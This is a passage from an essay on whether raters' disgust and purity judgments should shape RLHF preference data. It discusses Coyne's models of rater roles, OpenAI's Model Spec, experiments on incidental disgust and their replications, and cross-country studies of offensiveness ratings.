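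Pluralists have more trouble here, because some traditions have treated marriage across race or caste as pollution. People can hold such a view calmly, endorse it on reflection and apply it to themselves. A pluralist can still condemn it by arguing that fairness outweighs purity when the two conflict. That position is reasonable, but it requires ranking the moral codes, and a traditionalist may reject the ranking.

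### What this means for raters

Part of the appeal of RLHF is that raters can pick the better answer without explaining why. Kass similarly argues that people can recognise a moral horror without being able to explain what is wrong with it. A developer who trusts raters' unexplained judgments about tone or humour can't reject a moral judgment merely because it is unexplained. But when raters find a joke flat, their reaction is most of what the developer wanted to know, whereas when they find an act revolting, the developer still doesn't know whether it was wrong.

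Disgust, or anger that people call disgust, might help raters catch faults that their instructions don't mention. Suppose a user wants help writing affectionate letters to a lonely widower so that he will lend them money. One response contains charming letters, and the other is a refusal with an explanation. A rater with a checklist about violence, hate and sexual content might find that no item applies, yet be revolted by the first response. Kumar would say the revulsion is fitting. But the rater could also name a victim, so the developer could have reached the same label through a rule against exploitation. In general, disgust is easiest to trust when considerations of harm and fairness already give the answer. It would add the most information in cases like the dog dinner, but those are also the cases where it is hardest to check.

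The pluralist argument applies to those harder cases. If a developer tells raters to consider only harm and fairness, or throws out labels that rest on purity, it takes a moral position against many religious and non-Western populations. The developer may have good reasons for either policy, but neither is neutral. Atari and colleagues found that purity scores rise steeply with religiosity, so either policy would probably overrule devout raters most often, though how much working raters differ is a separate question.

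Such a policy might also fail to remove purity judgments. In *What Makes People Vote Republican?*, Haidt recalls interviewees who struggled to invent harms that would justify their gut reactions, such as a family getting sick from eating dog meat. Raters whose form lists only types of harm could do the same, and their purity judgments would then enter the data as safety concerns.

Developers who keep purity judgments in preference data still have to decide which ones to reward. One rater may object to a pork recipe on religious grounds, while another has no objection. Plakias allows that a person's disgust is evidence to onlookers that this person thinks someone has broken a norm. A developer reading labels is such an onlooker. A vote for response B may reveal something about the rater's norms, but it doesn't show whether an assistant should teach them to everyone else.

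A pluralist might be unhappy with both answers about the dog, because response A treats a moral conviction as a matter of taste and response B presents one tradition's verdict as fact. A better answer might say that the family injured nobody, but that some people would still think it wrong to treat a companion's body as food. A rater who can only choose between A and B cannot show a preference for that answer.

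## The case that it depends on what raters are for

Kelly and Kass disagree about whether people can learn from disgust that an act is wrong. A developer may not need to settle that dispute. On this third view, whether a rater's disgust should count depends on the rater's job. A clerk who applies a shop's returns policy should ignore her distaste for the goods, but someone answering a survey about what offends them should report their disgust.

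Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their choices give the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the developer disagrees. Coyne finds all three roles in published work on RLHF, usually without explicit defence. The paper discusses offensive song lyrics and political controversy but not disgust, so applying the roles to the family that ate its dog goes beyond the paper.

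### Extending the designers' judgments

Under extension, raters try to answer as the designers would. One of Coyne's examples is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". The developers wrote the labelling instructions and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. When hiring raters, they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

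In this role, a rater's disgust should carry no weight of its own. If the designers want the assistant to separate harm from distaste, she should choose response A (the family harmed nobody), even if the story disgusts her and she thinks the meal was wrong. If they want an assistant for a religious community to reflect that community's teaching about the body, she should choose response B (the act was degrading), even if the story doesn't disgust her. The designers can overrule her if she chooses otherwise.

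If raters are asked what the designers want, a developer can exclude disgust without having to tell a sincere rater that her moral opinion lacks support. Her opinion may be correct and still not answer that question.

But someone still has to decide the policy on dog dinners, and designers can feel disgust too. If they choose raters who agree with them, they may pass on their own reactions instead of the raters'. Coyne says extension risks elitism and paternalism because it leaves the decision to a few people. An advantage is that those people are clearly responsible for the result.

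### Raters as evidence

A developer might instead ask raters whether the family did wrong, and treat their answers as evidence. Disgust then counts only if it is reliable, and Kelly and Kass disagree about whether it is. By Condorcet's jury theorem, hiring more raters who judge independently helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each rater has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 raters will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If disgust lowers each rater's chance to 40%, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%.

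Coyne thinks Anthropic used raters as evidence in research published in 2022. The researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, didn't filter the raters by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Under those instructions, a rater who considers degradation a kind of harm could properly choose B.

For evidence about harm, Coyne thinks a varied pool of raters matters more than a representative one, because people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. People who use colostomy bags, for example, know how a coy answer about a leak would harm them. A representative pool would contain very few of them, and other raters, reacting with disgust, could easily outvote them.

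The developer could also be asking about the community. Coyne puts offensiveness in this category because only a community's standards settle whether a word is offensive. If the developer wants to know how many people would find A's calm tone offensive, the raters' disgust is part of what it is trying to measure, and raters who politely suppress it distort the result. The developer should also keep the percentage who were offended, not just the majority's answer, because it wants to know how opinions vary.

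Still, knowing what a community thinks doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. An accurate survey might find that most people in some town are disgusted by a photograph of two men kissing at their wedding. That finding wouldn't settle whether an assistant should treat the photograph as offensive.

### Raters as a small legislature

If raters have the authority to settle a question, they don't have to show that they got it right. A vote for B counts whether it came from disgust, a religious teaching or a reasoned argument, just as a vote in an election counts whatever the voter's reasons.

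Coyne thinks raters gain this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents, at least to some extent, to being bound by them. Coyne calls such a panel a "mini-legislature". If it voted 60 to 40 for B, the developer would have a reason to train the assistant toward B, even if every designer preferred A.

Few people would accept this without limits. A representative panel of white Americans in the 1950s might well have voted for an answer that called interracial marriage degrading. Coyne says only that the panel's discretion need not be unlimited and that, for instance, its view of what is harmful must be reasonable. Applying that standard requires someone to specify which views are unreasonable and explain why.

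The developer could limit the panel's authority by disallowing votes that rest on purity. That would exclude the marriage verdict, but it would also take the dog case away from the panel, and religious members could fairly complain that the developer had decided the outcome in advance. A narrower limit would disallow any answer that denies a group of people equal standing, whatever motivated the votes. This would exclude the marriage verdict and leave the dog case to the panel. It seems easier to defend because constitutions restrict elected legislatures in a similar way, though it still ranks fairness above purity. The developer would have to announce the limit beforehand. Coyne thinks that designers who overrule raters whenever they disagree with them have not given the raters any authority.

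### Judging as a good assistant would

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should align an AI system with the standards appropriate to its role instead of with preferences. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, rather than follow one person's preferences or human morality as a whole. They think RLHF often works this way already, though developers describe it differently, because raters are not usually choosing what they would want as users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses their phrase "goodness-of-a-kind" to explain that a rater judges whether a response is good for the kind of thing it is.

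People already expect professionals to set disgust aside. A good nurse talks plainly about a leaking colostomy bag, whatever she feels about it. A rater who asks which answer a good assistant would give can likewise set her disgust aside. This works well for illness and bodies, because medicine has established norms that an assistant can follow.

A standard based on the assistant's role works less well for the dog case, because people don't agree on what a good assistant does when a user asks for a moral verdict. An assistant modelled on a reference librarian would report what people think and why, which favours A. One modelled on a trusted adviser might give a verdict, and some trusted advisers would say the meal was degrading. Standards for the role stop raters from using their own disgust as a reason, but the disgust of whoever writes the standards can still shape them.

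The standards can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that preference data records people's judgments at one moment and doesn't update automatically after the assistant's release. If people stop being revolted by something, as Kass concedes they sometimes do, a reward model trained on today's data would still reflect the old reaction.

### OpenAI's written values

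OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. According to *LLM Specification*, an unofficial copy of the first draft from 2024, OpenAI wrote that draft partly as guidelines for the researchers and raters who create RLHF data. Raters who follow such a document are extending the designers' judgments to the responses they rate.

OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The new version rests on five values, none of which is purity. The model should above all be faithful to what people intend, and it should also minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*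 (2026) reports that minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Most rules are defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026), and OpenAI sets firm limits only where people need protection.

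Content that offends without harming anyone therefore seems to fall mostly under care. If so, the model would normally respect social norms about such content, but a user could ask it to do otherwise. This is an inference from the definitions of the values, and the details could differ for some kinds of content.

Earlier examples support the same conclusion. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), a user asks the model to "roast" them, and the model should generally comply despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. Another user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. It would be odd for OpenAI to want more moralizing about a dinner that harmed nobody than about a product that kills people.

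The comparison is limited because the user in the dog case has asked for a moral verdict and the tobacco user hasn't. If a user wanted help with a short story about the family and one response added a paragraph condemning them, a rater applying OpenAI's approach would have good reason to mark that response down. But when the user asks whether the family did wrong, the five values don't obviously favour A or B. Constantin reports that the model can take a side when asked, but that doesn't settle which side.

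The gap may be partly deliberate. OpenAI wrote in March that it did not want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This worry is reasonable, but when the designers have no answer, the rater has nothing to extend and may fall back on her own reaction. Examples of hard cases would help, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons.

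Publishing values at least lets outsiders see and dispute them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that organisations using RLHF must specify their ethics and answer questions about whose preferences they include and how they weigh them. The Spec partly meets the first requirement. It is written mostly by OpenAI's staff, dozens of whom have contributed text, though the company also uses public feedback. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave but doesn't guarantee that they will. OpenAI says that training sometimes teaches models behavior that conflicts with the Spec, and that it treats this as a serious bug. Such bugs would presumably include an assistant learning from raters' disgust to lecture people about what they eat.

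### Judgments a rater would stand by

Another proposal is to count only the judgments that a rater would still endorse after calming down, checking the facts and hearing objections. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick mention economists who think people have preferences about their own preferences, which RLHF ignores. A rater might prefer B but wish that her preference didn't come from nausea.

The proposal would help separate labels that look alike in the data. A rater who marked B only out of disgust would probably withdraw the label if asked about it the next day, while one who believes the meal was degrading would keep it.

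Reflection wouldn't remove settled convictions, even ugly ones. Many segregationists would still have opposed interracial marriage after reflecting on it. Reflection also doesn't always reveal what produced a judgment. Raters with more time might only invent better justifications than Haidt's interviewees did.

Another question is who decides what a rater would endorse. OpenAI addresses a similar question about users in the October Spec. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it notes that a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility but should leave the choice to the user rather than act on its own guess about the outcome. The same reasoning seems to apply to raters. A developer can ask them to reconsider, but if it discards labels because it guesses they would change their minds, it is presenting its own judgment as theirs.

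Whether raters should reflect before judging depends on their role. If the developer wants to know how many users will flinch at a response, a quick reaction is better evidence than a considered one. If raters are voting, their votes normally count even if they haven't thought hard, although a developer could ask them to deliberate as juries do. If they are only extending the designers' judgments, the designers should do the reflecting. Asking raters to reflect is most useful when the developer wants evidence about what is wrong, and then only if reflection makes raters more accurate.

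### Unrepresentative raters and mixed roles

Coyne says that few datasets are suitably representative or diverse, because labelling is expensive and developers rely heavily on crowdworkers. This doesn't matter under extension, but it matters a great deal if the developer wants evidence of public opinion. It undermines authority almost entirely, since the raters' main claim to authority is that they are representative.

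The dog study shows how large the error could be. In that study, 10% of the Pennsylvania students wanted someone to interfere, compared with 80% of the less-educated adults nearby. In a pool with nine students for every such adult, 17% would support interfering. An even mix would raise that to 45%, and two such adults for every student would raise it to 57%, so a majority vote would favor interfering. These differences come entirely from who is hired. When people in many countries use the same assistant, it is also not obvious which population the pool should match.

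Developers also often mix the roles, and Coyne describes three resulting failures. One is "self-defeat", in which parts of the process work against each other. For example, a developer might want to learn what the public finds offensive but dismiss raters who disagree with its staff, and so lose many of the people whose disgust it was trying to measure.

"Fragmentation" happens when raters have to guess their role. InstructGPT's developers told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standards. Suppose three raters given that instruction all find the dog case revolting. One chooses A because she assumes the company wants neutrality. Another chooses B because he thinks most people would, and the third chooses B because it fits her own moral views. The developer sees two votes to one for B and can't tell whose standards each rater applied.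 Coyne suggests such confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree, but doesn't test this.

Coyne calls the remaining failure "misattribution", in which a company misdescribes its raters' role. If a company says that a representative sample of the public decided what its assistant treats as offensive, but its staff picked raters who agreed with them, it appears to have handed over a responsibility that it actually kept.

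Raters can sometimes serve more than one purpose. If designers want raters to track public opinion, raters serve the designers by ignoring the designers' own tastes. Raters' judgments can also provide evidence and carry authority at the same time, much as people arguably accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. But raters can't represent the public independently while also copying the designers.

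Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate questions, each with its own process. In the dog case, the designers could decide how formal the answer should be, people with medical knowledge could judge whether it describes the risk of illness correctly, and a sample of the public could say whether the wording is offensive. The developer would still have to combine these judgments into one reward, and someone would have to decide how much offensiveness matters compared with accuracy. Coyne accepts this, but replies that any single score already contains such a weighting and that developers can ask which role should settle it. That is fair, but it means that defining raters' roles isn't enough to determine the reward.

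This leaves the question of whether the family did wrong. Coyne advises using evidence when there is a standard independent of what anyone believes, and extension or authority when reasonable people persistently disagree and no such standard settles the matter. Philosophers disagree about which case describes morality. A developer who thinks there is a fact about whether the meal was wrong has to return to the argument over whether disgust is reliable. One who thinks there isn't can skip that argument, but must then decide who should have the final say.

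## Does disgust change moral judgments or only accompany them?

Nussbaum and Kelly want people to discount their disgust when they judge an act, while Kass wants them to take it seriously. This advice matters more if disgust influences the judgment, and it may not. Someone might decide that the family was wrong to eat its dog and feel disgusted as a result. Ignoring the disgust would then not change the judgment.

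Psychologists can't easily test this with the dog story, because most changes that make the dinner more disgusting also change what the family did. Many have therefore used incidental disgust, which comes from something unrelated to the act being judged. If people judge bribery more harshly in a room that stinks, the smell is probably responsible. These experiments test only whether feeling disgust changes how people judge an act. Participants rated acts on scales and did not compare responses from a language model.

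### Hypnosis, smells and bitter drinks

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotized 64 people to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a particular word, and to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for some and "often" for the others. Participants then read six stories about wrongdoing, three of which contained their word, and rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100. Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, the average rating was 73.9 for stories with the word and 64.7 for stories without it.

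One of the six stories was about a man who ate his dead dog, and its wrongness rating was nearly the same with the word (65.3) as without it (65.6). Participants already rated the story 84 out of 100 for disgust without the word, so hypnosis had little room to increase their disgust. The researchers replaced the dog story with one about littering in their second experiment.

That experiment gave a smaller difference, 73.4 against 69.6 among 63 people, which was statistically significant on one test but not another. The researchers also added a story in which nobody did anything wrong. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. The disgust word raised his average wrongness rating from 2.7 to 14.0, and one participant explained that Dan seemed to be "up to something". An average of 14 is still near the innocent end of the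 scale, but it is odd that anyone condemned him.

In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues induced disgust in four other ways. They released a foul-smelling novelty spray, sat people at a filthy desk, asked them to write about a disgusting memory, or showed them a film scene in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet. The smell made people's judgments harsher in general. The other three methods did so only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

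Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water while they judged much the same stories that Wheatley and Haidt used, including the one about eating a dog. The bitter-drink group judged the acts far more harshly than either other group. The effect was clear among the 19 conservatives but not among the 25 liberals.

Psychologists compare such results using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, calculated it for each experiment:

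| Source of disgust | Participants analysed | Effect on moral judgments (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, first experiment | 45 | 0.53 |
| Hypnosis, second experiment | 63 | 0.25 |
| Bad smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Filthy desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Disgusting memory | 69 | 0.04 |
| Film scene | 133 | 0.27 |
| Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 1.16 means that a randomly chosen person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than one from the comparison group about 79% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The largest effect in the table comes from one of the smaller samples, and small samples often produce large effects by chance.

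### Pooling and repeating the experiments

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments on incidental disgust, 19 of them unpublished. The pooled effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. If judgments follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person who wasn't disgusted about 53% of the time.

Even this estimate may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. The published experiments averaged 0.17, while the unpublished ones averaged 0.03. Landy and Goodwin also applied a statistical correction to the published results. Small experiments should scatter evenly around the true effect, so if low results seem to be missing, the method estimates them and adds them back. This added ten results and lowered the average effect to −0.01.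 The method assumes that any unevenness comes from unpublished results, which isn't certain, but the unpublished experiments that Landy and Goodwin found also averaged close to zero.

Another reason Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as a plausible upper bound is that many of the experiments could have provoked disapproval as well as disgust. People watching the toilet scene may disapprove of the addict, and people sitting at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter. Either reaction could make their moral judgments harsher.

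Two of the pooled results gave the effect more support. Tastes and smells had an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.13 for pictures and films and 0.04 for imagined experiences. Disgust also seemed to make people judge innocent acts like Dan's slightly more harshly (0.21), though this result came from only 13 experiments and was again weaker in the unpublished ones. Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied in a paper whose title begins *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings*, and Landy and Goodwin answered with *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

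The result for taste relied heavily on the bitter drink experiment. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reported 11 attempts to repeat it in the United States and Europe, with a total of 1,137 participants. The bitter drink disgusted people as intended, and they rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust. But the average wrongness ratings were 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink.

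Schnall and colleagues suggested that disgust influences people more when they don't suspect a connection between the drink and the judgments. Ghelfi and colleagues found some support for this among participants who hadn't guessed the hypothesis. Those who drank the bitter liquid averaged 72.4, compared with 67.9 for those who drank water. But those who drank the sweet liquid averaged 72.2, so if the drinks had any effect, disgust was probably not the reason. The test of political differences was weaker because only 162 participants were conservatives.

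Other large studies also found little effect. Johnson and colleagues tested 1,412 people in two studies for *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (2016). Disgust didn't make their judgments harsher, regardless of how sensitive they were to their own bodily states. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (2016), Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox had people hold a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water while judging offences. The ice water group was the harshest, which suggests that discomfort can affect judgments at least as much as disgust. In a second study, the vomit group did recommend harsher punishment for purity violations than for other wrongs. Landy and Goodwin found no such difference in the pooled experiments, where the effect of disgust was 0.10 for purity violations and 0.11 for everything else.

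A more recent meta-analysis, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini's *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion, reporting an effect of 0.40 across 101 studies. Forty of those measured disgust sensitivity instead of causing disgust, and the other 61 averaged 0.30, still nearly three times Landy and Goodwin's figure. But Salvo and colleagues searched only for peer-reviewed publications, so they left out unpublished studies, where Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect. They included the original bitter drink experiment but not the 11 attempts to repeat it or Johnson and colleagues' two large studies from 2016. They also counted some outcomes that Landy and Goodwin had excluded, such as attitudes toward other social groups. They found little sign of publication bias, but tests for it can't make up for missing null results from large studies.

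Psychologists still disagree about whether disgust changes moral judgments. A response to Salvo and colleagues, *Disgust and moral judgment* (2025), calls the influence of incidental disgust contested, and Landy's review *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025) offers several possible ways to reconcile the findings. The large replications seem to deserve the most weight because they had enough participants to detect a moderate effect, but they can't rule out a very small one. Landy and Goodwin calculate that an experiment would need about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11.

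### People who are easily disgusted

The correlation with disgust sensitivity is much steadier. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found that more easily disgusted people tend to judge moral wrongs more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23. The two measures therefore share about 5% of their variance. If both follow a bell curve, the more easily disgusted of two people chosen at random will be the harsher judge about 57% of the time.

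This doesn't show that disgust makes anyone harsher. Landy and Goodwin point out that harsher moral standards could instead lead to more disgust. People often meet disgusting things because someone else has broken a rule, for example by not cleaning up after a dog, and a person who is strict about rules may notice such things more and be more disgusted by them. A third factor, such as political orientation, could also cause both disgust and harshness, since conservatives tend to be more easily disgusted than liberals and, in some circumstances, more punitive.

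The correlation may not be specific to disgust or to morality. In *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (2017), Landy and Piazza found that sensitivity to other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that disgust sensitivity also predicts judgments of competence and beauty. Some people may simply react strongly to most things. A rater like that could give the dog dinner an extreme wrongness score but, when comparing two responses, still choose the same one as everyone else.

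According to Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, very little evidence supports inferring from the correlation that a passing feeling of disgust has the same effect as a lasting tendency to feel it. A squeamish person has had years to form opinions about sex, food and cleanliness, and may apply them without feeling any disgust at the time.

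So if squeamish raters favoured response B (the act was degrading), a developer couldn't conclude that reducing their disgust would change their choices.

### Harm, purity or strangeness

Kurt Gray and colleagues doubt that purity has its own mental mechanism. They think people condemn acts like the dog dinner because they see harm in them. In *No absolutism here*, they criticize researchers for assuming that, because scientists consider genetically modified food safe, people can't object to it as harmful. Gray's group argues that people judge by the harm they perceive, and that they perceive it automatically, even in stories that researchers wrote to be harmless. On this account, a rater who condemns the family may picture a sick child or feel that the dog was harmed.

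Landy and Goodwin describe two experiments that support this explanation. Goodwin and two other psychologists gave people dilemmas in which someone had to commit incest to prevent serious harm. People's beliefs about which choice would cause the least harm predicted their verdicts better than how much disgust or sympathy they felt. In an earlier study, people judged a dinner guest who spat into a napkin. Whether they thought the act had affected someone badly predicted their verdicts better than how disgusting they found it.

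These results conflict with part of what Haidt, Koller and Dias found in 1993. In the groups they studied that were most inclined to moralize, being bothered by an act matched moral judgments more closely than perceived harm did. Gray's group thinks people condemn an act because they perceive a victim. Haidt thinks many people condemn it first and then look for a victim to justify their judgment, as some of the hypnotized participants did with Dan. Asking about harm and wrongness in the same questionnaire can't show which explanation is right, because the answers would agree either way.

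Moral foundations researchers have replied to Gray's group in an article published by SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They say they have reported since 1993 that educated Westerners have a mostly harm-based morality, but that harm isn't all of morality even for Westerners. They also accuse Gray's group of attacking a version of the theory they don't hold, in which each foundation is a sealed module with a yes-or-no output. That seems fair, but the weaker theory they do hold is harder to test, because if intuitions about harm and purity normally work together, evidence that people see harm in purity violations doesn't count against it.

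Gray's group also objects that the stories about purity tend to be strange, so someone who condemns a bizarre sexual act may be reacting to how unusual it is. One of the main arguments that purity is distinct is that people seem to care less about intent when they judge purity violations than when they judge harm. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) lists differences between purity and harm stories that might explain some or all of this gap, including how weird and how severe the act is, and whether it affects the person who does it or someone else.

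The dog story has the same problem. Eating a pet is disgusting, but it is also very unusual in the places where Haidt and colleagues told the story. A better comparison would include an act that is equally odd but less disgusting, such as a family dressing its dead dog in a business suit before burying it. If people condemned the burial nearly as much, disgust would explain little of their reaction to eating the dog.

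If raters who choose response B really perceive harm, some of them should switch to A (the family harmed nobody) on learning that the meat was safe and nobody in the family was upset. This information should make little difference to raters who are defending a standard of purity, or to raters inventing harms to justify a feeling, who can always invent another.

### When people say "disgusted" and mean "angry"

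Landy and Goodwin note that people often say "disgusted" when they are angry, which complicates even indirect tests. After reading about a moral wrong, people were more likely to complete "REVOL_ING" as "revolting" than as "revolving", but an angry person might do that too. Some studies may have added to the confusion by asking whether people felt "morally disgusted", which someone could easily understand as asking whether they disapproved.

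A study of children gives some idea of how people learn to call moral wrongs disgusting. In *Is Moral Disgust Socially Learned?* (2023), mothers and children rated things that carry disease as more disgusting than moral wrongs. The researchers concluded that children as old as eight use "disgust" for moral wrongs only metaphorically, if at all.

Other evidence suggests that adults do feel some real disgust at moral wrongs. After reading about one, people were more likely to choose a cleaning product when offered a gift. People who received unfair offers in the ultimatum game made facial movements typical of disgust, though critics think they may have been deliberately signalling disapproval. Salvo and colleagues pooled 78 studies of whether moral wrongs cause disgust and found an average effect of 0.55. The effect did not differ reliably between studies that asked people how they felt and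 studies that measured their bodies or behavior. If it came entirely from people using the word "disgust" loosely, it should be larger in the studies that asked them how they felt.

Most moral wrongs probably cause both disgust and anger. *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* compared pairs of stories that had the same disgusting details but gave the characters different degrees of responsibility for what happened. Readers found the stories both more disgusting and more infuriating when the characters had more responsibility.

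### Bad moods and bad items

Incidental disgust probably matters little for preference data. Even an effect as large as Landy and Goodwin's upper estimate would barely change how often a disgusted person judges more harshly than someone who isn't disgusted. Salvo and colleagues, who are much more confident that disgust matters, found almost no effect of dirty surroundings (an effect size of 0.05). A smell that made a rater a little harsher toward both responses would often not change which one the rater prefers.

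It is harder to tell whether disgust from one item affects judgments of later ones. Wheatley and Haidt found that hypnotic disgust was brief and did not spread to the next items. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, by Kugler, Noussair and Hatch, found that disgust did not make its 1,239 participants behave less ethically, so there is little reason to expect disgusted raters to cheat. But none of these experiments resembles a full day of reading graphic material, which could also leave raters tired or distressed.

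Integral disgust, the reaction to the item itself, could matter more. Someone who smells something foul while judging bribery may realize the smell is irrelevant and ignore it, but someone disgusted by the dog dinner has no such reason to ignore the feeling. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* reports the finding stated in its title. In Salvo and colleagues' analysis, judgments of other people became much harsher when the disgust was also directed at others (0.68) but not when it had no particular target (−0.03). Each average comes from a dozen studies or fewer, and the difference weakened when the researchers removed extreme results.

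A more disgusting act is usually also a different act, which makes the effect of disgust hard to isolate. In 2019, Jessica Tracy and colleagues addressed this by weakening the feeling while keeping the story the same. They gave participants either ginger, which reduces nausea, or a placebo, and then had them judge purity violations, a method Domes (2023) reused. Tracy and colleagues reported that ginger made some of these judgments milder. That is some of the best evidence that integral disgust affects moral judgment, although it needs more replication.

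A developer could use the same method on raters by giving half of them ginger before they compare responses A and B. If those raters chose B less often than the rest did, nausea would be part of the reason people prefer it.

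## Do raters' purity concerns show in their labels?

Researchers have asked raters about their moral convictions, or read the comments they leave, and checked whether people with stronger purity concerns label things differently. These studies examine how raters' convictions relate to their labels, not how disgust itself affects them. No known study has reduced raters' disgust, with ginger or by any other means, before they compared responses. Most of the evidence also comes from people who rated how offensive or harmful a single text or image was, rather than choosing between two responses.

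### Offensive comments in 21 countries

For the first large test, reported in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 online comments and then filled in the MFQ-2, the revised moral foundations questionnaire. Five of the 40 were plainly inoffensive and were included to catch careless participants. The rest came from datasets published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. About half of these had divided Jigsaw's raters, 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% contained moral language. All the comments were in English, and participants had to say that they read and wrote it well.

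Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Davani and colleagues therefore compared each person's moral scores with their country's average. People who scored one point above their national average for purity rated comments 0.05 points more offensive, and the difference for care was 0.14 points. Both results were statistically significant, but a country's average purity score did not reliably predict how offensive its people found the comments.

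An effect of 0.05 is tiny on either the five-point scale described in the main text or the 0-to-5 scale described in the appendix. If two people in the same country scored 1 and 5 for purity, the largest possible gap, their ratings should differ by only 0.2 points on average, while the standard deviation of ratings is roughly 1.3. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating from the person with the higher purity score would be harsher than a random rating from the other person about 54% of the time.

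The per-point figures probably exaggerate how much more care matters than purity. Most people score high on care, while purity scores vary more between regions, so gaps of two or three points are likely more common for purity.

Purity also explained a small part of why ratings of the comments differed by region. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups can be explained by a third variable. Of the six foundations, only care and purity had significant mediating effects, and purity's was about a fifth the size of care's.

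People with higher care and purity scores found the comments more offensive in the Arab countries, where the increase was largest, but less offensive in the group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Davani and colleagues think the Chinese sample may explain the opposite result in that group. Its offensiveness ratings were unusually low, and two-thirds of its members were between 30 and 50, a much larger share than in most other countries.

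Clear instructions might limit the influence of raters' own values. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which covered profanity and hurtful words meant to insult someone. Differences between regions were somewhat smaller among people who had the definition, but they remained. This comparison was only about regions, so it doesn't show whether a definition would weaken the link with purity.

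### What else a purity score might measure

Purity scores could predict offence partly because one of the MFQ-2's purity statements is about foul language. Someone who dislikes swearing will tend to score higher for purity and also rate an obscene comment as more offensive. This connection is weak evidence of how the same person would label an answer about sex, illness or a family that ate its dog.

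Davani and colleagues also tested each foundation separately. If people who agree with the purity statements tend to agree with the care statements too, part of the 0.05 attributed to purity may be an effect of care.

Their follow-up gives some reason to suspect this. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) sorted the same 4,309 people into six clusters, grouping those with similar moral scores. People in one cluster, mostly from sub-Saharan Africa, the Arab countries, and India and Singapore, agreed strongly with the statements for every foundation. People in another agreed weakly with most of them. Those who agreed strongly with everything may have strong convictions of every kind, or they may just prefer the high end of any scale, which would raise their offensiveness ratings as well.

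If shared values led people to the same labels, members of a moral cluster should agree with one another more than with outsiders. The researchers divided agreement within each group by agreement between its members and everyone else, so a ratio above 1 indicates a distinctive group. One moral cluster reached 1.46, another fell to 0.75, and the other four were between 0.97 and 1.05. Regional groups were more consistently distinctive, with six of the eight at 1.15 or above. Still, agreement within all the groups was low, ranging from 0.07 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

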